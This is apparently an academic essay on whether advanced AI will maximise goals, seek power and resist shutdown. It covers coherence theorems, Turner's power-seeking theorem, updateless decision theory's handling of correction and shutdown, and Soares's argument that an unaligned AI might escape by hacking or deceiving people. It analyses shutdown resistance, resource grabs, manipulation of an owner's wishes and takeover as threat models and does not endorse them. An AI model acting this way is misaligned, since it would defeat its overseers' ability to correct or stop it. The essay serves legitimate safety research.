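3. An agent far more capable than people that does these things will take what people need to live, and they will be unable to stop it.

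If all this is true, advanced AI will probably do enormous harm unless its designers choose the utility function very carefully.

The factory controller's reasons to resist being switched off depend on the details of its goal. Suppose the owner switches it off at four every afternoon and on again at eight the next morning. If its utility is the total number of paperclips it ever makes, disabling the switch lets it run for 16 more hours a night and make 1,600 more clips, at 100 an hour. If its utility is the number of clips in the bin at four o'clock today, it has no reason to keep running afterwards. It still has a reason to prevent an early shutdown, and to take wire from the factory next door if its own runs out.

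### Szabo, Dai and the charge of vagueness

Nick Szabo thought the whole discussion was too vague to be useful. In the remark that opens *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?*, he proposed asking only about computer security. If people could protect their computers against malicious software as well as the best ciphers protect messages, it wouldn't matter how clever the software was or what goals it had.

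Dai had once held a similar view. He wrote a widely used cryptography library partly because he hoped better security would help against future machine intelligences. By 2012, he had changed his mind for two reasons. Outside cryptography, attackers seemed to have a lasting advantage over defenders. He also thought that defining security requires mentioning goals. Suppose a hostile AI alters a robot servant so that it subtly serves the AI while believing it still serves its owner. We can't describe what has gone wrong without saying whose goals the robot now serves.

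Szabo replied in the discussion that goals are worth studying only for actual algorithms or clearly defined classes of them. The nearest equivalent to a goal he could find in software engineering was the *postcondition*, a statement that should be true when a program finishes. Other programs could check it and ignore the output of software that violated it. Dai answered that people were already trying to design algorithms with goals, such as practical approximations to AIXI, and asked whether they should avoid the word "goal" until they had finished.

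Another participant offered the utility function as a model of an AI's goals that was neither vague nor human-like. A commenter called Vaniver objected that it was unclear whether such a function assigns value to sensory inputs, mental models or external reality, and how it relates to an ordinary goal such as visiting London.

Dai thought having several competing definitions was different from being vague. Cryptographers have several formal definitions of "secure", and a system can meet one of them and still let an attacker steal information in a way its designer didn't foresee. Reaching that point took hundreds of researchers decades, whereas work on the goals of AI had barely begun. He asked why "hopelessly vague" should apply to those goals and not to cryptographic security as it stood in 1980. When a participant objected that UDT's utility function relies on an undefined mathematical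 intuition, Dai conceded that nobody had a fully precise definition. But he maintained that UDT at least settled Vaniver's question, because its preferences are about mathematical structures, not sensory inputs.

The critic who had called it incoherent to value external reality with a mathematical function then raised a different objection. He said Szabo's complaint was about the "utility function" in the fundraising arguments of the Singularity Institute, a research organisation that warned about dangerous AI. He thought those arguments used a term from economics in a way that made it seem to describe almost any AI that somebody might build. UDT's function, he said, was different and much more demanding. He doubted that anyone indifferent to the institute's concerns would want to build an agent with such a function, or be able to.

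Dai replied that he had offered UDT as only one way to implement real-world goals, and gave his looser definition in terms of modelling and prediction. The critic answered that formalising UDT's utility function was then irrelevant to whether the argument about dangerous utility maximisers was vague. He added that an AI that met the looser definition would not necessarily talk its way into control of the world, kill everyone and make paperclips.

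### A definition, a design and a forecast

The critic was right about this, and his point still limits what anyone can conclude from UDT. The two senses of "goal" support different parts of the argument. In the demanding sense, an agent maximises a fixed function over whole histories of the world. It is fairly easy to see why many such agents would seek more resources, but hard to show that future AI systems will be such agents. Dai's looser sense plausibly covers many systems that developers want to build, but it also covers a thermostat that learns how quickly a house warms up. That definition alone implies nothing about resources or shutdown. The argument works only if there is a single sense of "goal" in which AI systems will have goals and those goals will lead to trouble.

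Dai partly answered the charge of incoherence by showing that, for a simple world, the claim that an agent values paperclips and not camera readings is mathematically precise. The toy factory program has separate entries for the bin and the camera, so a utility function can count one and ignore the other. Making the same claim precise for our own world requires solving the translation problem, and building the agent also requires a working mathematical intuition. Dai's example from cryptography is a fair defence of unfinished research, but it can't show that this research will succeed.

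Whether anybody is likely to build such an agent depends on what people want from AI and what they know how to make, and both disputants offered evidence on this. The critic imagined a program that solves well-defined mathematical problems and whose goal lies entirely inside a formal model. Engineers could use it to design reliable cellular machinery and perhaps cure cancer, though its goal would not depend on whether the cells existed. He preferred such a program to an agent with plans of its own, and compared the choice to hiring an impartial mathematical genius rather than a brilliant, murderous sociopath.

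He also suspected that an AI with a goal about the world might find a way around the goal, as people get around evolution by using birth control. Dai answered that such an AI would be little use to its makers, so they would keep changing its motivation until they found one that lasted. He pointed to researchers such as Ben Goertzel, who were already trying to build general AI that perceives the world and acts in it. Another participant thought that a general system would be more useful than a mathematical one because it could work out which problems needed solving.

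Dai's expectation about demand has held up better than the critic's. Developers now sell language-model agents that pursue results on real computers, though these agents contain no written utility function. This supports the claim that people will build machines with goals in the looser sense, but gives much less support to the claim that those machines will maximise anything.

### Any agent can be described as a maximiser

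There is a quick way to make the first premise true, but it deprives the premise of its force. In his 2011 paper on agents that learn what to value, Dewey showed that one can rewrite any agent as a maximiser. Take any agent A whose action at each step depends on its history so far. Then define a utility function over complete interaction histories:

U(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one A would have taken at that point, and 0 otherwise

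An agent that maximises this function does what A does at every step. The proof works for a controller that makes paperclips, one that always runs at the same speed, and one that does nothing. If A sometimes acts at random, one can treat the random numbers as part of its input.

The same construction works for UDT. For any policy f, let U equal 1 if the agent's algorithm returns f(X) for every input X it receives in the execution histories, and 0 otherwise. If the mathematical intuition correctly predicts what the algorithm returns, f has the highest possible expected utility. Any policy that ties with f differs from it only on inputs that have no chance of occurring. Writing an agent in UDT's form therefore doesn't limit what it does.

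In 2018, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this point against a common inference that a superintelligent AI would have coherent preferences, would therefore maximise expected utility, and would therefore pursue goals in a way that endangered people. Shah replied that a robot that only ever twitches also maximises expected utility if its utility function assigns 1 to histories in which it makes those twitches and 0 to all others. An agent can therefore have a utility function over histories and still be harmless and useless. To conclude that an agent is dangerous, one must also make an assumption about which utility function it has.

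Simplicity seems to be the natural assumption to add. Suppose the controller can receive 1,000 different readings and has three speeds. A table listing an arbitrary policy takes about 1,585 bits, because each reading needs log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. If a 200-bit model of the factory and a 50-bit goal predict all 1,000 choices, they describe the controller in 250 bits. They also predict what it will do if someone installs a fourth speed, which the table doesn't cover. A utility function of Dewey's kind is never shorter than the table, because it has to include the whole policy.

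This is a good test of whether it is useful to describe a system as pursuing a goal. People generally pass it, if only roughly, which is why it helps to know that someone wants to catch a train. But the test applies to a system's behaviour, and an AI that doesn't exist yet has no behaviour to examine. Shah didn't deny that people might build goal-directed AI, but he thought the case for expecting it had to come from elsewhere, such as people's desire for machines that help them achieve their own goals.

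### Avoiding exploitation

A more ambitious defence of the first premise starts from the threat of losing money. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, by the philosopher Adam Bales, examines what he calls the EU (expected utility) argument. Its supporters claim that an agent can avoid exploitation only if it acts as though it were maximising expected utility. They expect artificial general intelligence, which Bales defines as AI at least as cognitively capable as humans, to avoid exploitation, and conclude that it will act like an expected utility maximiser. Bales argues that this reasoning fails, although he thinks people can learn something about how to model advanced AI from the way it fails.

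In 2023, Thornley attacked its central claim. Writers on AI risk had often cited "coherence theorems", which supposedly show that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will sometimes choose a strategy that is worse than another available to it. Thornley went through the results they cited and found none that proved this. He focused particularly on *completeness*, the assumption that, given any two options, an agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

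Suppose the controller can make 800 steel clips, 790 steel clips or 500 brass clips. It prefers 800 steel clips to 790, but has no preference between the brass clips and either number of steel clips. This differs from ordinary indifference, because if the controller were indifferent between the brass clips and 790 steel clips, it would have to prefer 800 steel clips to the brass ones.

The controller can avoid being exploited without acquiring a complete set of preferences. If it starts with an order for 800 steel clips and someone offers to exchange it for the brass order, it may accept, because it prefers neither. Without a further rule, it may then exchange the brass order for 790 steel clips, which leaves it ten clips worse off than when it began. Thornley proposes a rule that the agent should never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. Since the controller gave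 up 800 steel clips, the rule forbids it to accept 790, so it keeps the brass order.

John Wentworth, with David Lorell, replied later that year that an agent with incomplete preferences may still have a reason to complete them. They treated such an agent as a committee whose members can each veto a change. Imagine that one member of the controller's committee counts steel clips and another counts brass clips. Tomorrow, one of two trades will become available, with equal probability:

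| Trade | Steel clips | Brass clips |
|---|---|---|
| First | +100 | −10 |
| Second | −10 | +100 |
| Expected result of agreeing today to accept either | +45 | +45 |

Without an agreement, one member will veto whichever trade appears tomorrow, and the controller will gain nothing. If the members can make a binding agreement today, each expects to gain 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = 45 clips of its favourite kind. Both therefore want the controller to commit to accepting either trade. After that, the controller behaves more like an agent with an exchange rate between steel and brass.

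The reply shows that incomplete preferences can be unstable, but it doesn't show that they must turn into a single utility function. An agent that values a steel clip anywhere from a tenth to ten times as much as a brass clip would accept both trades. The agreement leaves the clips' relative value unsettled within that range, and the members may never meet another set of trades that benefits them both. Also in 2023, Sami Petersen proposed a more careful rule for choosing with incomplete preferences and proved that agents who follow it avoid strategies that are worse by their own preferences.

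An updateless agent doesn't need the binding agreement, because it compares policies before it learns which trade is available, and "accept either trade" is better than "refuse both" by both standards. This connects UDT to Wentworth and Lorell's argument. However, UDT's preferences are complete because its designers assumed a utility function that assigns a number to every combination of histories. The theory therefore isn't evidence that an AI that starts without such a function will develop one. UDT also lacks some of the usual support for expected utility, since, as Nesov argued, an agent that makes only one choice can't be exploited through a series of choices.

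Shah's objection would stand even if a coherence argument succeeded. Suppose an agent pays a dollar to exchange A for B, another to exchange B for C, and a third to exchange C for A. If its utility function ranks complete histories, it may value making the exchanges, just as someone pays for a ride that ends where it began. Calling the three dollars wasted presupposes that the agent cares about money and about which item it ends up with. This is a reasonable assumption about an AI that manages a company's accounts, and we make it because we know what the company wants the AI to do. Bales likewise recommends spending less effort on a formal model of how such an AI decides and more on clarifying what goals, if any, it is likely to develop.

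### The power-seeking theorem

In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the best-known mathematical argument that most utility functions about the world would give an advanced AI that maximised them a reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown. They considered an agent in a world with a finite number of states and a reward for each state. The reward describes the agent's goal mathematically, and need not arrive through a channel that the agent could seize. They then asked which policy would be best under many different assignments of rewards.

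A small case contains the main idea. A machine can shut down, which is permanent, or stay on. If it stays on, it can later choose between two other permanent outcomes, A and B. It cares only about where it ends up. Give the three outcomes the rewards 1, 2 and 3 in every possible order:

| Reward for shutdown | Reward for A | Reward for B | Best first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
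| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |

Shutdown is best under two of the six assignments, and staying on is best under the other four. Staying on is more often best because it leaves two of the three outcomes available while shutdown leaves one, not because the machine values staying on for its own sake. With 99 other outcomes instead of two, shutdown would be best under only 1% of assignments.

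The general proof also works by exchanging rewards. Swapping the rewards for shutdown and A turns any assignment that makes shutdown best into one that makes staying on best. Different assignments lead to different results, so at least as many favour staying on as favour shutting down. Turner and colleagues extended this to larger worlds, where one action leads to a set of possible futures that contains a copy of everything available after another action. For at least half of the ways to rearrange any set of rewards, the action with more futures is at least as good.

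They also defined an agent's power at a position as roughly the average reward it could obtain from there if its goal were drawn at random. In the small example, suppose each outcome's reward is drawn independently between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The average reward from shutting down is 1/2. A machine that stays on can take the better of A and B, which averages 2/3. It has more power in this sense because it has more outcomes to choose from, whatever it goes on to do.

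The theorem requires that the agent find the best policy and that its rewards depend on the state of the world. At least for the result about shutdown, the agent must also be patient enough that the final outcome counts for more than anything it collects on the way. The theorem covers outcomes of any kind, so it applies equally to an AI that takes over a country and a robot that avoids a dead end in a maze. In 2022, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli relaxed the requirement that the agent find the best policy. They showed that a similar tendency occurs in other decision procedures if changing a parameter, such as the goal, can redirect the agent to different outcomes in the right way.

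Turner later warned against treating the theorem as evidence about trained AI systems. The theorem concerns policies that are optimal for randomly chosen reward functions. Training uses a particular reward and rarely finds the best policy for it, and that reward need not become the network's goal. The theorem is still correct about optimal policies, but anyone applying it to a language model must first show that training selects goals in a similar way.

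### How strong the tendency is

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also studied agents with randomly chosen desires. In 2024, he reported that such agents are biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve their desires, or allow more choices later. He found no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list. He concluded that the biases give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence is likely to lead to catastrophe.

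The preference for leaving less to chance shows how small such a bias can be. Suppose one action has a guaranteed outcome, and each of two others leads to one of two further outcomes with equal probability. Suppose also that the utilities of all five outcomes are drawn independently from the same normal distribution. Averaging two utilities makes extreme values less common, so the guaranteed action is more likely than either of the others to be the best, and also to be the worst. It is the best about 37% of the time, compared with 33% if there were no bias. Knowing this helps very little in predicting what a particular agent will do.

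The bias towards having more choices can be much larger, as the example with 99 outcomes shows. But gaining resources can also reduce a controller's options. A controller that buys a second device may have to sign a ten-year contract for wire, which leaves it with fewer plans to choose from. A controller that fights people for control of the world could also be destroyed. To apply the result to takeover, one has to compare the futures that would follow an attempt, including those in which it fails, with the futures that would follow cooperation.

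In 2025, Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler raised a different objection, the timing problem, which concerns only the claim that rational agents will preserve their goals. An agent is irrational in the relevant sense if it has a goal and fails to take the necessary means to it. An agent that gives up its goal was taking those means before the change and has a different goal afterwards, so it doesn't fail in this way.

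Their argument shows that an agent can drop a goal without reasoning badly. It seems less effective against an agent that uses its present utility function to rate the predicted results of its actions. If a controller expects to make fewer paperclips once it stops valuing them, it will rate a plan to stop valuing them below a plan that keeps the goal, because it still has the goal when it chooses. Southan and his co-authors could answer that rationality does not require the controller to keep its goal until it makes that comparison. But for an AI whose designers built in the comparison, the requirement comes from the design. Their argument also does not affect the controller's incentives to acquire wire or stay switched on, because these help with a goal it has throughout.

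### Counting functions over histories

Moving from states to execution histories increases the number of outcomes that end in shutdown. The three-outcome machine had one entry for shutdown, but a history also includes how the machine shut down. If the machine can print any one of ten messages first, and utility can depend on the message, then ten different histories end in shutdown.

Give every history an independent random utility from the same continuous distribution. Each is then equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the machine prefers to shut down is just the share of histories that end that way:

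| What the utility function distinguishes | Histories ending in shutdown | Histories ending in A or B | Chance that shutdown is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the outcomes | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| Ten messages before shutdown | 10 | 2 | 83% |
| Ten messages before every outcome | 10 | 20 | 33% |
| Ten before shutdown and 1,000 before each of the others | 10 | 2,000 | 0.5% |

The last row is the most realistic in one respect, since a machine that stays on has more time to print things. But the physical situation and the consequences for people could be the same in all four rows. The percentages change because somebody has chosen which differences between histories may matter to the machine and treated them all equally. This is called choosing a *measure*. Without a measure, "most utility functions" has no meaning, because there are infinitely many functions of every kind.

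Many utility functions over histories also reward nothing except the agent's own outputs. Dewey's construction gives one for every policy. Suppose the controller has ten possible readings and three settings, "normal", "high" and "stop". There are then 59,049 policies and the same number of functions that each reward exactly one of them. If all of these functions are equally likely, the controller will stop at any given reading in exactly one third of cases, so it has no general tendency to keep running. Turner pointed out in 2021 that the tendency to seek power disappears in this way if utility can depend freely on an agent's whole history of actions and observations.

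Now suppose that a fraction w of the probability goes to functions that count paperclips and favour running at every reading, and the rest goes to functions that reward a single policy. The chance of stopping at a given reading is then (1 − w)/3, which is 33% if w is 0.01 and about 3% if w is 0.9. Supporters and critics of the danger argument can agree on every theorem and still disagree about w.

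The universal prior favours short programs, and a rule such as "return 'stop' for every input" is very short. A function that recognises paperclips in the history of a universe needs all the code for the translation problem, which could be enormous. If that code takes 300 bits more than a rule about outputs, the prior gives the paperclip function less than 10⁻⁹⁰ times the weight. Utility functions drawn from this prior would therefore mostly give UDT agents trivial goals. Some of these agents could still be dangerous. For example, an agent that wanted to print as many 1s as possible would have a reason to protect its power supply, and perhaps to take over other power supplies.

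Nobody plans to choose an AI's goals this way. Developers pay for systems that finish work in the world, and they discard systems that print 1s. The relevant measure is over the goals that designers and training are likely to produce, and neither UDT nor the power-seeking theorem includes one. This suggests restating the second premise to cover only the goals that companies try to give their systems, such as running a factory or completing a software project. Extra resources would often help with those goals. This version is closer to Omohundro's original reasoning about the chess robot, and it doesn't require a count of all possible goals.

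### From resources to harm

An agent that benefits from more resources won't necessarily fight people for them. It has to compare the likely gain with the risk of losing what it already has. Suppose the controller is certain to make a million paperclips if it cooperates. If it tries to take over the world, it will make 10¹⁵ with probability p and none otherwise. If its utility is the number of clips, it will try whenever p is above one in a billion.

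Under the bounded function N / (N + 1,000,000), cooperation has a utility of 0.5 and a successful takeover almost 1, so the controller will attempt a takeover only if p is above about 0.5. Both functions increase with the number of clips, so both satisfy the premise that resources are useful, but only the unbounded one makes a nearly hopeless attempt worthwhile. The bounded agent is still dangerous if it is confident of winning, and an agent far more capable than people might have good reason to be.

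People's defences therefore matter as much as the utility function, and this is the most persuasive part of Szabo's position. He thought that anyone worried about powerful AI should study security and also law, which many generations had tested against people with very different values. If laws and secure computers could reliably restrain an AI, its goals would matter less. A participant in the 2012 discussion accepted that even superhuman machines with alien goals would then be fairly manageable. But he noted that the weak are easier to restrain than the strong, and that the law depends on the loyalty of the forces that enforce it. He thought controlling such machines would be more like civilian control of the military than the regulation of ordinary citizens. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face also fits Dai's view that attackers have the advantage, since agents with no known utility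 function got past defences meant to contain them.

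## How updatelessness affects goal change, shutdown and bargaining

Suppose somebody built a factory controller that follows UDT, and its utility function turned out to be mistaken or unfinished. The owner might want to correct the controller, switch it off or make a deal with it. UDT fixes in advance how the controller responds to new information, including news that its owner is unhappy with it.

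### Why the agent has little reason to rewrite itself

An agent is *reflectively consistent* if it would keep its decision rule when given the chance to replace it. Updating agents often would not. For example, before Omega examines its code and tosses the coin, an updating agent would rewrite itself to pay after heads, since the change is worth $4,950 on average. A UDT agent already follows that policy, so it would gain nothing from the change.

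In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) develop this idea into a theorem about UDT1.1. They assume the world responds only to an agent's behaviour, not to how its code produces that behaviour. Then for every policy that involves rewriting the agent's code, another policy has the same outward effects without any rewriting. For example, instead of resoldering its own circuits and then acting differently, a robot could pretend to use the soldering iron and then act differently anyway. The two policies have the same expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

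The proof is easy because UDT1.1 chooses everything in one calculation and never has to trust a later version of itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, since a real agent would have to work some things out as it went along. UDT1 considers one input at a time, but the corresponding theorem needs stronger assumptions. In one version, each rewrite can change only one response, and the agent must know how good its later choice will be before it knows what it will choose.

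There may also be exceptions. In the discussion of Demski's *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2024), a commenter compared a person programming an AI today with that AI making a decision a thousand years later. The person's choice probably correlates most with other people's choices, and the AI's with those of other advanced machines. If the two choices correlate with those of different groups, the earlier decision-maker may have a reason to bind the later one. Demski thought that a theorem would have to assume this problem away.

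The proof doesn't depend on what the utility function ranks. If the designers wanted paperclips but wrote a function that counts camera readings, the controller still has no reason to switch to the goal they intended. An updating agent with the same function would also protect that function. UDT removes the conflict between an agent's earlier and later choices, but it doesn't improve the agent's goal.

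### Paperclips or staples

Designers who know that their goal is unfinished might want the agent to learn the rest of it. Suppose the factory's owner wants either paperclips or staples, and will say which on the first morning. The designers give each possibility a prior of 0.5. The factory can make 10 paperclips or 6 staples, and the controller can follow four policies:

| Policy | Score if each branch counts only what the owner wants there | Score if every branch uses an even mixture of both goals |
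|---|---|---|
| Make what the owner asks for | 8 | 4 |
| Always make paperclips | 5 | 5 |
| Always make staples | 3 | 3 |
| Make what the owner doesn't ask for | 0 | 4 |

In the first column of scores, obeying is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8. The controller obeys without changing its prior, just as an updateless agent can act on the result of an experiment. In the second column, every paperclip or staple is worth ½, whatever the owner says. Ten paperclips are worth 5 in either branch and six staples are worth 3, so the controller makes paperclips even when it understands that the owner has asked for staples.

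If the designers had written the even mixture as a fixed goal, an updating agent would also ignore the owner. Updating and updateless agents behave differently when the mixture reflects uncertainty about what the owner wants. In *Geometric UDT* (2025), Demski describes this problem with puppies and rainbows in place of paperclips and staples. He calls possible goals "nosy neighbours" if they also count what happens in branches where some other goal is the right one.

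Suppose both goals in the factory are nosy. If the owner really wants paperclips, paperclips count in both branches, and likewise for staples. Always making paperclips scores 0.5 × (10 + 10) = 10, while obeying scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8. These are twice the scores in the last column, so the ranking is the same. After hearing "staples", an updating agent rules out that the owner wants paperclips and makes staples, while a UDT agent still gives that possibility half the weight and makes paperclips.

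Demski's example of a nosy goal is caring about what happens in the Game of Life as mathematics, not only on the computers one can see. He thinks human values may well be nosy, so he doesn't want to solve the problem by giving nosy goals a probability of zero.

A commenter replied that if both goals really are nosy, the agent should make whatever is cheapest. Demski agreed, provided that the even mixture best describes what people want. But if people have one true goal and don't yet know which it is, he argued, ignoring the answer could be an avoidable disaster. That seems right for the factory, where an owner who wanted staples all along would have little reason to be satisfied that the controller had maximised the designers' earlier estimate.

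### Accepting correction and shutdown

An off switch raises the same problem. Suppose there is a 90% chance that running the factory is worth 10 and a 10% chance that it does damage worth −20. The owner will discover which is true and press "stop" if the factory is doing damage. If the controller counts only the real effect in each branch, stopping when told scores 0.9 × 10 = 9 and always running scores 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, so the controller stops when told.

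If every branch instead uses the average of the two possible values, running is worth 7 and stopping is worth 0, so the controller keeps running after the owner presses the button. Making a UDT agent uncertain about its goal therefore doesn't guarantee that it will accept shutdown. Whether it does also depends on how its utility function combines the possibilities.

As a simple remedy, a commenter on *Geometric UDT* suggested making the agent care about matching people's wishes only in its own branch. This produces the first column of scores, but the agent may still try to influence those wishes. If the controller's utility function counted whatever the owner asked for, and it could persuade the owner to ask for paperclips every time, it would score 10 instead of 8. Dewey's value learner had the same weakness.

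Demski and colleagues describe a related ideal, in which the AI trusts people enough not to interfere when they decide to modify it or switch it off. Their theorems concern an agent's trust in its own later choices, so they don't show that a UDT agent would trust anyone else.

### Open-minded updatelessness

Some researchers have proposed letting the prior change in some circumstances. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin considered agents that discover a possibility they had never thought of. A closed-minded agent sticks to its original plan, while an open-minded one works out what prior it should have had at the start, given the new possibility, and then follows whichever policy still available to it is best under that prior.

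The main example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Alice's opponent predicts her policy perfectly and moves first. If her policy is to keep going no matter what, a normal opponent swerves and she loses nothing. If her policy is to swerve when she sees the opponent keep going, the opponent keeps going and she loses 1. If they crash, she loses 10.

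Now suppose some opponents are crazy and never swerve. If p is the probability of meeting one, never swerving has an expected utility of −10p and swerving has −1, so swerving is better when p is above 0.1. Suppose Alice has never considered crazy opponents until she sees one keep going. A closed-minded Alice crashes into every crazy opponent. An open-minded Alice might decide that she should have assigned a probability of 0.5 to meeting one, which gives never swerving an expected utility of −5, so she swerves.

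But a normal opponent can exploit this. If it foresees that Alice will think of crazy opponents and swerve, it keeps going to make her think of them, and she loses 1 instead of nothing. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both avoid this kind of exploitation and follow the policy that is best under its revised prior. They prefer that policy, even though an agent that follows it will sometimes be exploited.

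This doesn't solve the problem with staples, because the designers included staples in the prior from the start. The controller learns from the owner's request which possibility is true, but the request doesn't add a new one. Macé and colleagues leave open whether an agent should be open-minded about its values too.

### An agent that never stops listening to lizards

In his defence of open-minded updatelessness, Demski worries that a UDT agent with a broad prior might never learn. He imagines a prior that gives equal weight to Earth and to Lizard World, where lizards reward agents for behaving as though they updated. If the lizards' reward for a policy of refusing to pay Omega is larger than the average gain from paying on Earth, the agent refuses on Earth, however much evidence it has that there are no lizards. Giving weight to an imaginary world where agents are rewarded for ignoring their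 off switches could be just as harmful.

Dai objected that other agents have this problem too. For example, an updating agent might avoid apples all its life because it expects a god to reward it after death. Demski answered that evidence can lower an updating agent's confidence in such a god, and people can also correct its estimates. A UDT agent, however, always gives the lizards their original weight. This difference is real, though a sensible prior would help in both cases.

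One remedy is for the agent to update on each fact after a delay, so that it eventually stops making sacrifices for worlds it knows are not real. If Omega asked for $100 every week because of the same coin toss, the agent would eventually stop paying, though Dai saw nothing wrong with paying forever. The agent also loses reflective consistency, because before the update it would want to rewrite itself so that the update never happens.

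In another of Demski's examples, people want an AI to use their own prior but have only narrowed that prior down to two candidates. They would want the AI to find out which is theirs and switch to it, especially if the other would lead to disaster. An AI with a fixed prior that averages the two might never do this. Demski concludes that an agent should be able to revise its view of which prior is correct. That could make correction possible, but it requires a rule for which discoveries may change the prior, and he doesn't claim to have one.

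### Geometric UDT

Geometric UDT treats the possible goals as parties to a negotiation. If they can't agree, the agent does what an updating agent would do. It departs from that default only for a policy that is better for the goals concerned, and chooses the policy with the largest product of gains:

Product = Π [EUᵢ(policy) − EUᵢ(default)]

Here EUᵢ is the expected utility of a policy according to possible goal i. The mathematician John Nash proposed this way of dividing the benefits of a bargain. Demski had earlier used a simpler version, in which no deal is worth nothing, to show how it limits sacrifices for other branches. An agent with $500 can pay Omega $100 up to five times after the same toss, and each payment earns it $10,000 in the other branch:

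| Payments | Balance in the other branch | Balance in the paying branch | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice and then stops. An agent that maximised the average balance would pay all five times.

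In the factory, the default is to make what the owner asks for, which produces 10 paperclips and 6 staples across the two branches. Always making paperclips would produce no staples, so the agent can't choose that policy. No other policy makes more of one product without making less of the other, so the agent keeps the default. But doing the opposite of what the owner asks produces the same totals, so the designers would also need a rule that settles ties in favour of the default.

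The guarantee is weaker than it seems, because a nosy goal can gain from what happens in the other branch. Suppose the factory has different wire in each branch. It can make 10 paperclips or 12 staples where the owner wants paperclips, and 20 paperclips or 6 staples where the owner wants staples. Obeying in both branches produces 10 paperclips and 6 staples in total, while disobeying in both produces 20 paperclips and 12 staples. The product of the gains over obeying is (20 − 10) × (12 − 6) = 60, and no other policy does better. Both goals gain from this bargain, but the owner gets staples when they want paperclips and paperclips when they want staples.

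Geometric UDT also has trouble with goals that are exact opposites. If one possible goal counts paperclips as good and another counts them as equally bad, any change that helps one hurts the other. The best product of gains is then zero, and the agent can't tell an improvement for every other goal from the default. Demski expects this to be common with machine learning, which may produce such a broad set of possible goals that every goal has an opposite. He suggests requiring agreement only from a "winning coalition" of goals that very probably includes human values. A commenter found a simpler flaw, which is that two losses can look like a gain. If a policy makes two goals worse off by 3 and 4, the product is (−3) × (−4) = 12. The designers can prevent this by excluding any policy that makes a goal worse off than the default.

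Demski has since sketched a more general approach, in which designers decide which facts are part of the uncertainty about what matters. If they include every fact, the agent updates as usual, and if they include none, it follows ordinary UDT. An agent that cares only about the real world could treat Omega's coin as one of these facts and refuse to pay. The factory's designers could include the owner's wishes and leave out the coin. Demski is unsure of the details, and somebody would still have to decide which facts to include.

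### Learning and commitment

Even with the right goal, an updateless agent has to deal with other agents. In 2024, Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on versions of UDT, argued that we shouldn't count on updatelessness to keep advanced AIs out of conflict. He thinks every agent faces a trade-off, because learning a fact helps it act well in its actual situation but can also make it give up a commitment that would have influenced others. The agent can't learn everything and then decide which facts to use, because that decision would depend on what it had learned.

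The game of Chicken shows how this can go wrong when neither driver can predict the other. Suppose giving way has a utility of −1 and a crash has a utility of −10 for each driver. If each is 95% sure that the other will give way, committing to keep going has an expected utility of −0.5, which is better than the −1 from giving way. Both commit before they learn more, and they crash. Each chose the best policy under its prior, but both priors were wrong about what the other driver would do.

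Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that a rational agent should never need to fear information. In his view, an updateless agent can learn anything and then respond as its earlier self would have wanted. This is a fair description of UDT1.1, but the earlier self still has to predict how other agents will respond to its policy. Two drivers who predict each other's responses badly can still crash. Soto thought it unlikely that most superintelligent AIs would settle on the same degree of updatelessness and coordinate easily.

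### Blackmail and cooperation

UDT has clearer implications when other agents can predict a UDT agent's policy. If an owner threatens to destroy a UDT controller's paperclips unless it behaves, the controller might ignore the threat, like the stock-trading agent in the story about the virus, because a policy of refusing gives the owner less reason to threaten it. The threat works only if giving in leads to a better result for the controller than a known policy of refusing.

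A UDT agent can cooperate for equally selfish reasons. In the game that Kimi played, a UDT agent facing an exact copy of itself gets 1 point if it cooperates and 0 if it defects, so it cooperates. If its opponent is a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, the agent gets 2 points for defecting and 1 for cooperating, so it defects.

Nate Soares used this example in 2022 to argue against the idea that an AI with an advanced decision theory would leave people a share of the universe. Such an AI cooperates only when it expects to get more of what it wants. If people release a paperclip maximiser by mistake, it has no reason to reward them afterwards. Soares expects it would usually escape by hacking or deceiving people, but he also considers the case where people control its release.

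Suppose the AI promises people half the universe if they release it. They release it with probability 0.6 if it would keep the promise, and 0.5 if it would break it. The AI can expect 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 of the universe if it would keep the promise, and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 if it would break it. Keeping the promise is better for the AI only if people are more than twice as likely to release an honest AI as a dishonest one. Soares doubts that anyone could understand an alien mind well enough to distinguish the two that reliably without also being able to build an AI that wanted good things. The two sides would also have to agree on what people were asking for, which raises the translation problem again.

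If people asked for only one star system, which Soares puts at roughly 10⁻²⁴ of the reachable universe, the AI would give up almost nothing, so even a tiny effect of its honesty on their decision to release it would justify granting the request. Soares replies that a superintelligence could study the people who released it and become almost certain that their decision hadn't depended on whether it would do so. Their decision would have depended on this only if they could have recognised this particular AI as a cheat, and being better than chance at judging AIs in general isn't enough for that.

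The strongest reply does not require reading the AI's mind. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi 2024) defends the use of simulations against Soares's criticism, and traces the idea to a 2007 post by Rolf Nelson. In worlds where people keep control, they could simulate AIs that seem to have taken over, and reward those that leave people alone. Suppose an AI gives such worlds a thousandth of the weight of those where it wins, and people there would use a thousandth of their universe to make paperclips for it. The reward is then worth about a millionth of a universe to the AI, which is vastly more than a star system.

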